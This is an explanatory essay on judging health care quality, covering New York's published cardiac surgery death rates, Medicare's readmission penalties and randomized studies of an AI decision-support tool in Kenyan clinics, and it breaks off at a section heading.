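The team measured how sick patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending rose 8.5 percent for heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania and a similar 9.4 percent in the other states. For bypass patients, it fell 7.0 percent in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed flat elsewhere. So surgeons in the two states that published death rates had shifted toward healthier patients. After controlling for differences between hospitals, the team estimated a smaller shift of 2 to 5 percent.

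A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass operation within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in a hospital the year before. Angioplasty became less common for both sicker and healthier patients, and fewer patients had either treatment within a day of arriving. The sickest heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was probably an improvement.

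Patients who had been in a hospital in the year before their heart attack did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, a large increase given the average of about 9 percent for all heart attack patients. Second heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. Deaths within a year rose by 0.8 points assuming publication took effect in both states in 1993, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant assuming New York's effect began in 1991. Healthier patients had more surgery but no measurable benefit, and hospital spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the published rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

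That conclusion is weaker for patients as a whole than for sicker patients. When the team allowed for a separate trend in New York and Pennsylvania, the average effects on treatment, heart failure and deaths were no longer significant, and healthier patients had fewer readmissions for heart failure. Sicker patients still fared worse relative to healthier ones, both in this analysis and when the team compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

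### Why the verdicts differ

Peterson and colleagues counted deaths among people who had the operation, while Dranove and colleagues counted bad outcomes among everyone who might have needed it. The choice of group affected the results. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they too found an improvement, as the share who died within a year fell by about 1 percentage point.

A made-up case shows how both results can be right. Suppose 1,000 people need bypass surgery. For 800 of them, the operation has a 1 percent risk of death. The other 200 have an 8 percent risk of death with the operation and a 15 percent risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 24 people die, or 2.4 percent. If they turn away half of the high-risk patients, 16 of the 900 people they operate on die, or 1.8 percent. But 15 of the 100 people they turned away also die, so total deaths rise from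 24 to 31. Risk adjustment exposes this only if the recorded traits identify the high-risk patients.

Peterson and colleagues looked for signs that patients were losing access to surgery. They found that fewer New Yorkers were leaving the state for a bypass, 11.3 percent in 1992 compared with 12.5 percent in 1987, and that elderly heart attack patients in New York had become more likely to get one. Dranove and colleagues also found an increase in operations, but they differed in asking who was getting them. The two teams contradict each other on whether bypass patients were becoming sicker. Peterson and colleagues reported that patients' risk before surgery had increased, whereas the spending data suggest that it had decreased.

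Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after publication began, too few to capture much of the benefit from weak surgeons leaving or hospitals improving. They suggested that states report on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, which would leave surgeons less room to choose their patients. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, pointed out that rating individual surgeons gives them a reason to avoid difficult patients, while rating hospitals gives surgeons a reason to pass those patients to the colleague best able to treat them.

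In response to this concern, New York has excluded patients in cardiogenic shock from its public reports since 2006. These patients have dangerously low blood pressure because their heart is failing. Surgery may be their best chance of survival, and the department did not want surgeons to refuse to operate for fear of raising their own death rates. The exclusion removed 610 operations from 2013 to 2015, or 1 percent of the total. It covers only obvious extreme cases, so a surgeon may still hesitate to operate on a less extreme patient who is sicker than the data show.

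### Two errors in reading adjusted rates

Richard Lilford, who had argued for process measures in 2007, wrote *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (2010) with the American physician Peter Pronovost. It followed a scandal at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust that investigators had examined because of its high death rate. Lilford and Pronovost objected mainly to overall death rates for whole hospitals, but their two arguments apply to any adjusted rate.

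The first concerns what they call the case-mix adjustment fallacy, the mistake of attributing all the difference that remains between hospitals after adjustment to quality of care. A model can adjust only for traits that somebody has measured accurately. The remaining difference may equally come from chance or from something about the patients that nobody recorded.

Lilford and Pronovost thought quality of care could explain only a little of the variation in adjusted death rates between whole hospitals. A study of American hospitals had found that 0.25 percent of admissions ended in an avoidable death. If about 5 percent of patients die in the hospital, only one death in 20 is avoidable. A hospital that prevented every avoidable death would lower its death rate from 5 to 4.75 percent, yet adjusted rates across British hospitals varied by about 60 percent.

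The remaining difference also depends on who does the adjusting. Iezzoni describes how Massachusetts gave four vendor teams the same records of 2.5 million hospital stays and asked for adjusted death rates. The four methods produced different results, perhaps partly because one used 95 percent of the stays and another only 28 percent.

The second argument concerns the constant risk fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a risk factor raises risk by the same amount everywhere. Lilford and Pronovost give the example of diabetes, which might be more dangerous for patients in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, a suburb of Birmingham. A model that applied the average effect to both places would then predict too few deaths in Glasgow and too many in Four Oaks, which would make Glasgow's care look worse than it is.

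The same thing happens when hospitals differ in how thoroughly they record an illness. Suppose hospitals X and Y treat identical patients equally well. Each has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have mild diabetes and 100 have severe diabetes. The death rate is 2 percent without diabetes, 4 percent with mild diabetes and 10 percent with severe diabetes, so each hospital has 30 deaths. X records every case, but Y records only the severe ones. In the pooled data, 8 percent of the patients recorded as diabetic die, compared with 2.1 percent of the others. The model applies these averages to both hospitals.

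| | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crude death rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Patients recorded as diabetic | 200 | 100 |
| Expected deaths | 32.9 | 27.1 |
| Adjusted death rate | 2.7% | 3.3% |

The crude rates were correct, and the adjustment created a difference that does not exist.

New York's program is better protected against this than most. The department checks samples of the data against medical records, and Chassin and colleagues report that the audits found no significant difference between the expected death rates before and after correction. But an audit can't help if diabetes is more dangerous in one place than in another.

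Lilford and Pronovost also made an exception for heart surgery, which depends so heavily on technical skill that an unusually high death rate may be credible evidence of poor practice. They added that this evidence weakens as the worst performers improve or leave, because chance then accounts for more of the remaining variation. New York seems to have reached that stage with bypass surgery, since 37 of its 38 hospitals had death rates statistically indistinguishable from the state average in 2015.

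### Death rates as a prompt for inspection

Defenders of adjusted rates can accept both objections and still use the rates to decide where to investigate. An inspector can visit a hospital with a high rate to find out whether its care is bad, without assuming that it is. New York already does this in part. Its Cardiac Advisory Committee reviews the results, visits some hospitals and has advised some to bring in outside consultants.

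University Hospital in Brooklyn was the only hospital with a significantly high death rate in 2015. It lost 6 of 36 bypass patients, while a statistical model predicted fewer than one death. A hospital with average care and the same expected deaths would have a result that bad by chance about once in 8,000 times. Even among 38 hospitals, luck is an unlikely explanation. The patients may have been sicker than the data showed, or the surgery may have been poor, and somebody has to read the case notes to tell which.

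Lilford and Pronovost called this argument "seductive" and agreed with it up to a point, but they objected that a public investigation is itself a punishment. The death rate at Mid Staffordshire led to one investigation, two government reviews and an independent inquiry, all expecting to find faults. They did not claim that the hospital was blameless. Other hospitals might have looked just as bad under the same scrutiny, but nobody examined them, and Mid Staffordshire had not stood out in the regular patient survey.

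This objection is strong against public inquiries but weaker against an unpublicized visit from other surgeons, which does little harm to a good hospital if the alarm is false. For the same reason, a death rate that is reliable enough to justify a visit may be too unreliable to publish next to a surgeon's name. Inspection also doesn't help the patients whom surgeons turn away, because the death rate that would trigger a visit doesn't include them.

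## Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions

New York published its surgeons' death rates and left patients and hospitals to act on them. Medicare went further, and since October 2012 it has paid less to hospitals whose patients are too often readmitted soon after going home. Congress created these penalties, called the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, in 2010 to save money and to spare patients the infections and muscle loss that a second stay can bring.

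### How the penalty works

CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, defines a readmission as an unplanned stay that begins within 30 days of discharge. The stay can be at any hospital and for any diagnosis, so a heart attack patient who comes back with pneumonia still counts. The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS later added chronic lung disease, hip and knee replacement, and bypass surgery. Under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), readmissions after sepsis will affect payments from fiscal year 2030.

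For each condition, CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio, which is much like New York's ratio of observed to expected deaths. The main difference is that CMS replaces the observed count with a model's estimate, which pulls hospitals with few patients toward the average. An online appendix by the economist Atul Gupta (2020) gives the formula for the early years of the program. For each condition with a ratio above 1, CMS calculated:

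penalty = (excess readmission ratio − 1) × Medicare's payments for that condition

Suppose a hospital receives $50 million a year from Medicare for inpatients, including $2 million for 200 heart failure patients at $10,000 each. At an average hospital, 40 of these patients would return within 30 days, but at this one 44 do. A patient who returns twice in that period counts only once. The ratio of 44 to 40 is 1.1, so the hospital loses a tenth of the $2 million, or $200,000, which is 0.4 percent of its Medicare inpatient income. Good results for pneumonia can't offset the loss, because Medicare pays no bonus for a ratio below 1.

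The four extra readmissions cost this hospital $50,000 each, five times the price of a heart failure admission. This multiplier is roughly one divided by the normal readmission rate. MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), an evaluation by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts it at almost 5 for heart failure and over 20 for hip and knee replacement, after which few patients are readmitted. As readmissions become rarer nationally, the penalty for each extra one grows. In 2013, MedPAC suggested that Congress drop the multiplier.

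The law caps a hospital's total penalty at 3 percent of its base Medicare payments, up from 1 percent in the first year. In 2018, 81 percent of hospitals were penalized, losing $217,000 on average. The share was so high because CMS compared each hospital with the national average, and a hospital could be penalized for doing worse than average on any one of six conditions. Most penalties are small. In fiscal year 2026, only 8.1 percent of hospitals faced a cut of 1 percent or more, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

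### Who answers for a readmission

CMS counts a readmission against the hospital that sent the patient home. That hospital can help prevent readmissions, for example by checking the patient's prescriptions and booking an appointment with the family doctor. But readmission also depends on whether the family doctor follows up, whether anyone at home can help, and whether the patient can pay for the drugs. MedPAC calculated a narrower rate that includes only readmissions that were related to the first stay and that better care might have prevented. It was about 5 percentage points lower than the rate of unplanned readmissions, which was 16.7 percent in 2010.

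Attribution means deciding which provider is responsible for an outcome. One common rule assigns the outcome to the provider the patient visited most often, another assigns it to the first provider to treat the illness, and a third divides responsibility among everyone involved. The same outcome can be assigned to different providers depending on the rule.

An ambulance takes a woman with a heart attack to hospital A, which transfers her the next day to hospital B to have a blocked artery opened. Hospital B sends her home with five prescriptions, one of which she can't afford. Over the next three weeks she sees her family doctor twice and a cardiologist once, and neither finds out that she isn't taking that drug. On day 24, hospital C admits her with heart failure.

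| Rule | Who answers for the readmission |
|---|---|
| The hospital that sent her home (Medicare's rule) | Hospital B |
| The first provider | Hospital A |
| The provider with the most visits | The family doctor |
| Equal shares | A, B, the family doctor and the cardiologist, a quarter each |

About 10 percent of heart attack admissions end in a transfer like hers. When Atul Gupta studied the program, he assigned those patients to the first hospital.

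None of these rules establishes who caused the readmission, which would require knowing whether the woman would have stayed well if B or her family doctor had acted differently. Iezzoni cites Donabedian's term "attributional validity" for the conviction that differences in outcomes are due to the quality of care (in a chapter of *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement*, edited by Smith, Mossialos and colleagues). A rule can be useful without meeting that standard, as long as the provider who pays can prevent some of the bad outcomes.

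The rules also create different incentives. If the provider with the most visits has to pay, a doctor can avoid the charge by seeing difficult patients less often. If the four providers split the charge equally, each has only a quarter of the incentive to prevent a readmission. Medicare's rule gives one hospital a strong incentive, and B gains nothing by steering the woman to C, because a return to any hospital counts. Even so, readmissions to a different hospital have increased since the program began, according to *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*. Other research has linked such readmissions to longer stays and more deaths in the hospital.

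### Comparing hospitals with similar patients

None of the four rules accounts for the drug the woman couldn't afford. Risk adjustment could, but CMS adjusts for age, sex and diagnoses, not for income. Barnett, Hsu and McWilliams found 22 other patient characteristics that predicted readmission, 17 of which differed between the hospitals with the highest and lowest readmission rates, according to the American Hospital Association. For example, patients at the hospitals with high rates had more chronic conditions and less education. The researchers concluded that Medicare was penalizing hospitals largely for the patients they serve.

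The case against adjusting for poverty is that it could hide worse care. If poor patients return more often partly because their hospitals treat them badly, an adjustment would excuse that treatment. There is some evidence for this. A government study that MedPAC cites found that low-income patients had worse outcomes, but also that hospitals with many such patients did worse even after correction for patient mix. However, these hospitals often have tight budgets, and a fine leaves them less money to improve.

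MedPAC proposed publishing every hospital's readmission rate without adjusting for patients' income, but setting penalties by comparing similar hospitals. Congress adopted this way of setting penalties. Since October 2018, CMS has grouped hospitals by the share of their patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and compared each hospital with its group's median. Suppose the median ratio is 1.05 among hospitals with many poor patients and 0.97 among those with few. A hospital in the first group with a ratio of 1.04 would have been penalized under the old cutoff of 1.00 but no longer is. A hospital in the second group with a ratio of 0.99 would have avoided a penalty before but now receives one.

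The change shifted some of the penalty burden to hospitals with wealthier patients, according to Washington University School of Medicine. It also helped hospitals in states with generous Medicaid programs. This is a weakness of the method because equally poor patients may qualify for Medicaid in one state but not another.

A more recent criticism is that CMS based the penalties only on patients in traditional Medicare, although private Medicare Advantage plans now cover more than half of the people on Medicare. RISE reported that University of Michigan researchers estimated that leaving these patients out shifted $284 million to $297 million a year in penalties between hospitals, more than half of the total. CMS is now adding them to the calculation.

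### How much of the fall in readmissions was real

Readmissions fell after Congress passed the law. MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016, the share of patients readmitted fell from 19.0 to 15.9 percent after a heart attack and from 23.6 to 21.4 percent after heart failure. The rate fell by 1.7 percentage points for pneumonia and 0.7 points for conditions outside the program. Risk-adjusted rates fell further, by 3.4 points for heart attack, 3.3 for heart failure and 2.6 for pneumonia.

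An adjusted rate also falls when a hospital records its patients' illnesses more thoroughly, as in the earlier example of two hospitals and diabetes. If 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients return every year but fuller records raise the expected number of returns from 200 to 220, the adjusted rate drops from 20 to 18.2 percent.

Ibrahim and colleagues examined 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014, at 3,259 hospitals in the program and 1,115 exempt hospitals. University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* reports that the number of recorded secondary diagnoses rose by 39 percent at hospitals in the program and by 20 percent at the others. The way hospitals coded diagnoses could account for 63 percent of the fall in readmissions. The team could not tell whether hospitals were exaggerating diagnoses, had recorded too few before, or had sicker patients.

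Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), found that a change in the electronic claim form explained much of the increase. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. A new version, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81 percent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, and two months later 70 percent listed eleven or more. Deliberate gaming would also have been difficult, because CMS takes most of the diagnoses in its risk formula from the patient's care in the previous year.

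Ody and colleagues then recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. With all diagnoses, adjusted readmissions fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster between the law's passage and the first penalties than before. With nine, they fell 0.54 points a year faster, so the new form accounted for 48 percent of the change. Ibrahim's figure is higher, at 63 percent, partly because it covers every increase in recorded illness, not just the effect of the form.

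The remaining half may not be due to the program either. Readmissions for the same three conditions fell about as fast at exempt hospitals. They fell more slowly for other conditions, but those started with lower rates, and the percentage declines did not differ significantly. Ody and colleagues concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

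Other evidence suggests that the penalties had some effect. MedPAC found that raw readmission rates, which coding can't change, fell by 13.2 percent for conditions in the program and by 4.5 percent for the rest. Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) used differences in the size of the penalties hospitals faced, and attributed two-thirds of the fall to the penalties. By contrast, *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no larger fall at hospitals where Medicare patients filled more of the beds. This is a weaker test because, as Gupta's appendix shows, the penalty depends on a hospital's results and payments for each condition, and hardly at all on its total Medicare income.

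### Did more patients die?

A hospital can avoid a readmission by preparing patients better for going home, which should save lives, or by refusing to take them back, which could lead to deaths.

Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, followed 115,245 heart failure patients in a registry of 416 hospitals. They compared the years before the law with the years after penalties began. The adjusted share of patients who returned within 30 days fell from 20.0 to 18.4 percent. The share who died rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent within 30 days and from 31.3 to 36.3 percent within a year.

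These are large increases, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effects from those of other changes. MedPAC pointed out that these patients' use of hospice care doubled between 2010 and 2014. When Gupta and colleagues left out hospice patients, the increase in deaths within 30 days was no longer significant, though a small increase within a year remained. Leaving out hospice patients also removes many of the deaths, so this result weakens the finding but doesn't refute it.

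Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, tested whether deaths rose faster after the law than before it. They divided 8.3 million hospital stays into four periods of two and a half years, two before the law and two after. Heart failure deaths within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 0.49 and 0.52. The later increases exceeded the first by 0.22 and 0.25 points, or two to three deaths per 1,000 patients. For pneumonia, the increases above the earlier trend were 0.22 and 0.40 points. Deaths after heart attacks fell relative to the trend.

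Most of the additional deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted. This could happen if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed, but also if more dying patients were choosing to leave the hospital. Counting deaths from the day of admission, as in the Cleveland figures, partly separates the two explanations, because where a patient dies doesn't affect the count. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, the penalties were not associated with a significant increase for any of the three conditions. Their measure of the earlier trend is also fragile, because it is based on a single change between two periods.

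*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used much the same Medicare data but plotted monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014. It checked whether the trend changed when Congress passed the law and again when penalties began. This method, an interrupted time series, detects sudden changes in trend well but can miss gradual ones. The trend in readmissions bent downward when the law passed. Deaths after discharge among heart failure and pneumonia patients were already rising before the law, and their trend did not change significantly at either date.

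Khera and colleagues also reported deaths in the hospital, which fell for all three conditions. The last column of this table combines their figures to estimate how many patients died at either stage.

| 2006 to 2014 | Died in the hospital | Died within 30 days of discharge | Died at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 10.4% to 9.7% | 7.4% to 7.0% | 17.0% to 16.0% |
| Heart failure | 4.3% to 3.5% | 7.4% to 9.2% | 11.4% to 12.4% |
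| Pneumonia | 5.3% to 4.0% | 7.6% to 8.6% | 12.5% to 12.3% |

A shift of deaths from the hospital to the weeks afterward could explain all of the increase in deaths after discharge for pneumonia, but less than half of it for heart failure. The rest of the heart failure increase may reflect sicker patients, since hospitals were admitting fewer people with the condition and probably treating milder cases without a stay. In MedPAC's later update, risk-adjusted deaths fell for every condition from 2010 to 2017. But recording more diagnoses lowers risk-adjusted death rates as well as readmission rates, and MedPAC acknowledged that coding accounts for some of the decline.

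Comparing hospitals avoids some of these problems, because a nationwide change in hospice care or claim forms affects them all. If turning patients away was killing people, deaths should have risen most where readmissions fell most. In a 2017 study of about 3,500 hospitals, Dharmarajan and colleagues found no such pattern for heart failure. The correlation between changes in readmissions and changes in deaths was 0.066, so hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to do very slightly better on deaths. MedPAC got the same figure with data up to 2016. Atul Gupta compared hospitals under more and less pressure and found that the penalties reduced deaths from heart attacks.

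Together, these results make a large increase in deaths unlikely, but they do not rule out a small one among heart failure patients. The correlation could also be near zero because better discharge planning saved some patients while refused admissions harmed others.

### Readmission as a surrogate outcome

A second hospital stay is unpleasant and risky, so readmission matters to patients in itself. But Medicare also uses a low readmission rate as a surrogate for good care and recovery, and a patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. According to Michigan Medicine, 16 percent of hospitals were in effect rewarded for low readmission rates even though their patients were more likely to die in the month after discharge.

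Patients can also return to the hospital without being counted as readmissions, because the hospital may treat them in the emergency department or keep them under observation, sometimes overnight, without formally admitting them. MedPAC found that adjusted readmissions for conditions in the program fell by 2.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2016. The fall was 1.7 points when it included observation stays. When it included emergency visits as well, returns rose by 0.3 points.

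MedPAC doubted that hospitals were using observation stays and emergency visits to escape penalties, because both increased just as much for other conditions and for people who had not recently been in a hospital. Many patients may also prefer a few hours in the emergency department to another admission. Still, a hospital's readmission rate can improve while just as many of its patients come back. In Lebanon, readmissions fell after the country tied hospital payments to them. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* gives better care as the likely reason, but could not determine how much of the drop came from hospitals refusing to take patients back.

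An outcome measure can therefore mislead in much the same way as a process measure. A hospital can satisfy an auditor by recording that a nurse gave discharge instructions, even if the patient didn't understand them, and it can lower its readmission rate by keeping returning patients under observation instead of admitting them. In 2019 MedPAC recommended replacing the program with one that also scores hospitals on deaths, hospital-acquired harms such as infections, patient experience, and spending. In the version it modeled, hospitals would have as much to gain from preventing deaths as from preventing readmissions.

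## An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

In the hospital cases, researchers had to compare providers that differed in many ways besides the quality of their care. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, researchers could run an experiment. They randomly chose which clinicians had an AI assistant, graded the clinicians' notes, and phoned the patients to ask how they were. The notes were better with the assistant, but it is still unclear whether the patients' health was better too.

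### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The assistant, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Each time the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model. It then shows the reply as a color. Green means no concern. Yellow is a bell that the officer can click for advice. Red is a pop-up warning about a possible danger, and the officer has to acknowledge the warning before continuing but can disregard it.

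NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart, which was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

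An earlier version gave advice only when officers pressed a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from that version for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of the records, but 7.8 percent contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered harmful. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all visits, but they adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases where it appeared. Follow-up found no patients harmed by that advice.

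### Penda and OpenAI's first study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new, automatic version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had it with those who didn't, across 39,849 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

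A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. When two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

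These results cover only the period from March on. They exclude the first month, when treatment errors fell by a statistically insignificant 4 percent and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues. By the end, 20 percent of visits with AI Consult finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40 percent among clinicians for whom the software ran silently. The reduction in errors is therefore the combined effect of the tool and a management campaign.

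Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the notes.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Physician graders | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The models' ratings mostly showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Clinicians with AI Consult had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and other models from the same company may rate such notes too highly. The models' ratings matched physicians' ratings slightly more often than physicians' ratings matched each other, which Korom and colleagues see as support for using models as graders.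 But a grader with a slight bias toward AI-influenced notes could match physicians on most visits and still exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 39 percent answered. Among them, 3.8 percent of the patients treated with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. The two groups were about equally likely to seek care outside Penda. That measure is flawed, because a patient who wants an antibiotic and gets one may be content with a bad prescription. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere less often than those who had received only appropriate ones, 7.9 percent compared with 12.3 percent.

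Penda also reviewed 12 safety reports one by one, much as Codman had examined his bad results. One concerned an infant who died after a visit early in the rollout. The software had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

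The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event, ranging from a wrong prescription or missed diagnosis to death. The measure therefore included some errors in the process of care. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost track of only 90, so follow-up was much more complete than in the first study. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

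Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the groups did not differ significantly.

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits, and those written with the tool got clearly better grades. The adjusted odds ratios for a better grade were 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. If half of the notes written without the tool reached a given grade, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 63 percent of those written with it did.

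Officers often failed to follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 72 percent of cases, so it must have faulted many officers who followed the advice only partly.

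Agweyu and colleagues also checked how officers handled several common conditions.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% of 145 | 46% of 170 | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drugs given despite a negative test or no test | 20% of 30 | 24% of 29 | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% of 2,799 | 5.5% of 2,783 | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
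| Patient classified as at risk of diabetes | 50% of 2,904 | 54% of 2,896 | 0.88 (0.78–0.98) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under 5 | 38% of 130 | 36% of 120 | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |

Only the diabetes result was significant, and it is hard to interpret. Agweyu and colleagues think AI Consult may have led clinicians to classify some patients as "already diabetic" rather than "at risk", which would be an improvement. The numbers for fever, malaria and malnutrition are too small to show much. The result for high blood pressure is more informative, because the upper end of its interval is an 8 percent increase in the odds of a new diagnosis.

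Antibiotics cost an average of $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it. After adjustment, the saving was 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents Penda paid for the model. But the team analyzed costs only after the trial and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 4 cents also excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. Officers in the two groups gave antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often, so the saving may have come from cheaper drugs.

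The 826 patients who answered a survey gave a median satisfaction score of 4 out of 5 in both groups, which is unsurprising since patients never saw the alerts.

### Why adjustment reversed the result

Failures were slightly more common with AI Consult in the crude figures but less common after adjustment. The crude odds ratio is (102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560), or about 1.08. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.43, and would be wider if it allowed for the tendency of the same officer's patients to have similar results. Both odds ratios are compatible with no effect, but it is unusual for adjustment to change the direction of a randomized trial's result.

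The probable reason is that Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers rather than patients. The 16 clinics had 103 officers, an average of only six or seven each. In the first study, Penda had split the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomizing the officers in small blocks but do not mention balancing them by clinic, and the patients ended up very unevenly spread.

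| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Mathare North | 303 | 92 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Langata | 64 | 221 |

The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients with AI Consult and 9 percent of those without. If treatment fails more often there for reasons unrelated to the tool, the AI group will look worse than it should.

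This can reverse a result. In an invented example with two clinics, North has sicker patients than South, and the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each.

| | With AI | Without AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 0.74 |
| South | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 0.75 |
| Both clinics together | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 1.07 |

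The tool helps at each clinic but seems to do slight harm in the combined figures, because half of the AI patients came from North and only a quarter of the others did. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare patients within each clinic and then average the results. Agweyu and colleagues' model does something similar by estimating a separate baseline risk for each clinic and each officer.

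We can only infer that the same thing happened in the real trial, because the paper does not give the number of failures at each clinic. Some evidence supports the inference. The estimated effect favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, although the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, so these are not 14 independent results. Korom and colleagues had also found that error rates varied notably between Penda's clinics. The malnutrition figures reverse in the same way, with more diagnoses in the AI group but an adjusted odds ratio below 1.

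However, the clinics would have to differ a good deal. For an odds ratio of 0.77 to be right, the AI group's risk of treatment failure without the tool must have been about 2.8 percent, compared with 2.0 percent in the other group. If Zimmerman were the only unusual clinic, treatment without AI would have had to fail for about 7 percent of its patients, compared with 1.6 percent elsewhere. Smaller differences among several clinics are more plausible. A few officers may also have contributed. If one officer with AI Consult saw many patients and had many failures, all those failures would count in the crude rate, but some would be attributed to that officer in the model.

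NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 expressed as a reduction, and few readers would guess from it that more patients had failed treatment with the tool than without it. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gave the crude failure rates of 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. The adjusted figure is the better estimate if differences between the clinics explain the reversal, but it depends more on a statistical model than the result of a well-balanced trial would.

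### Why the trial could not settle the matter

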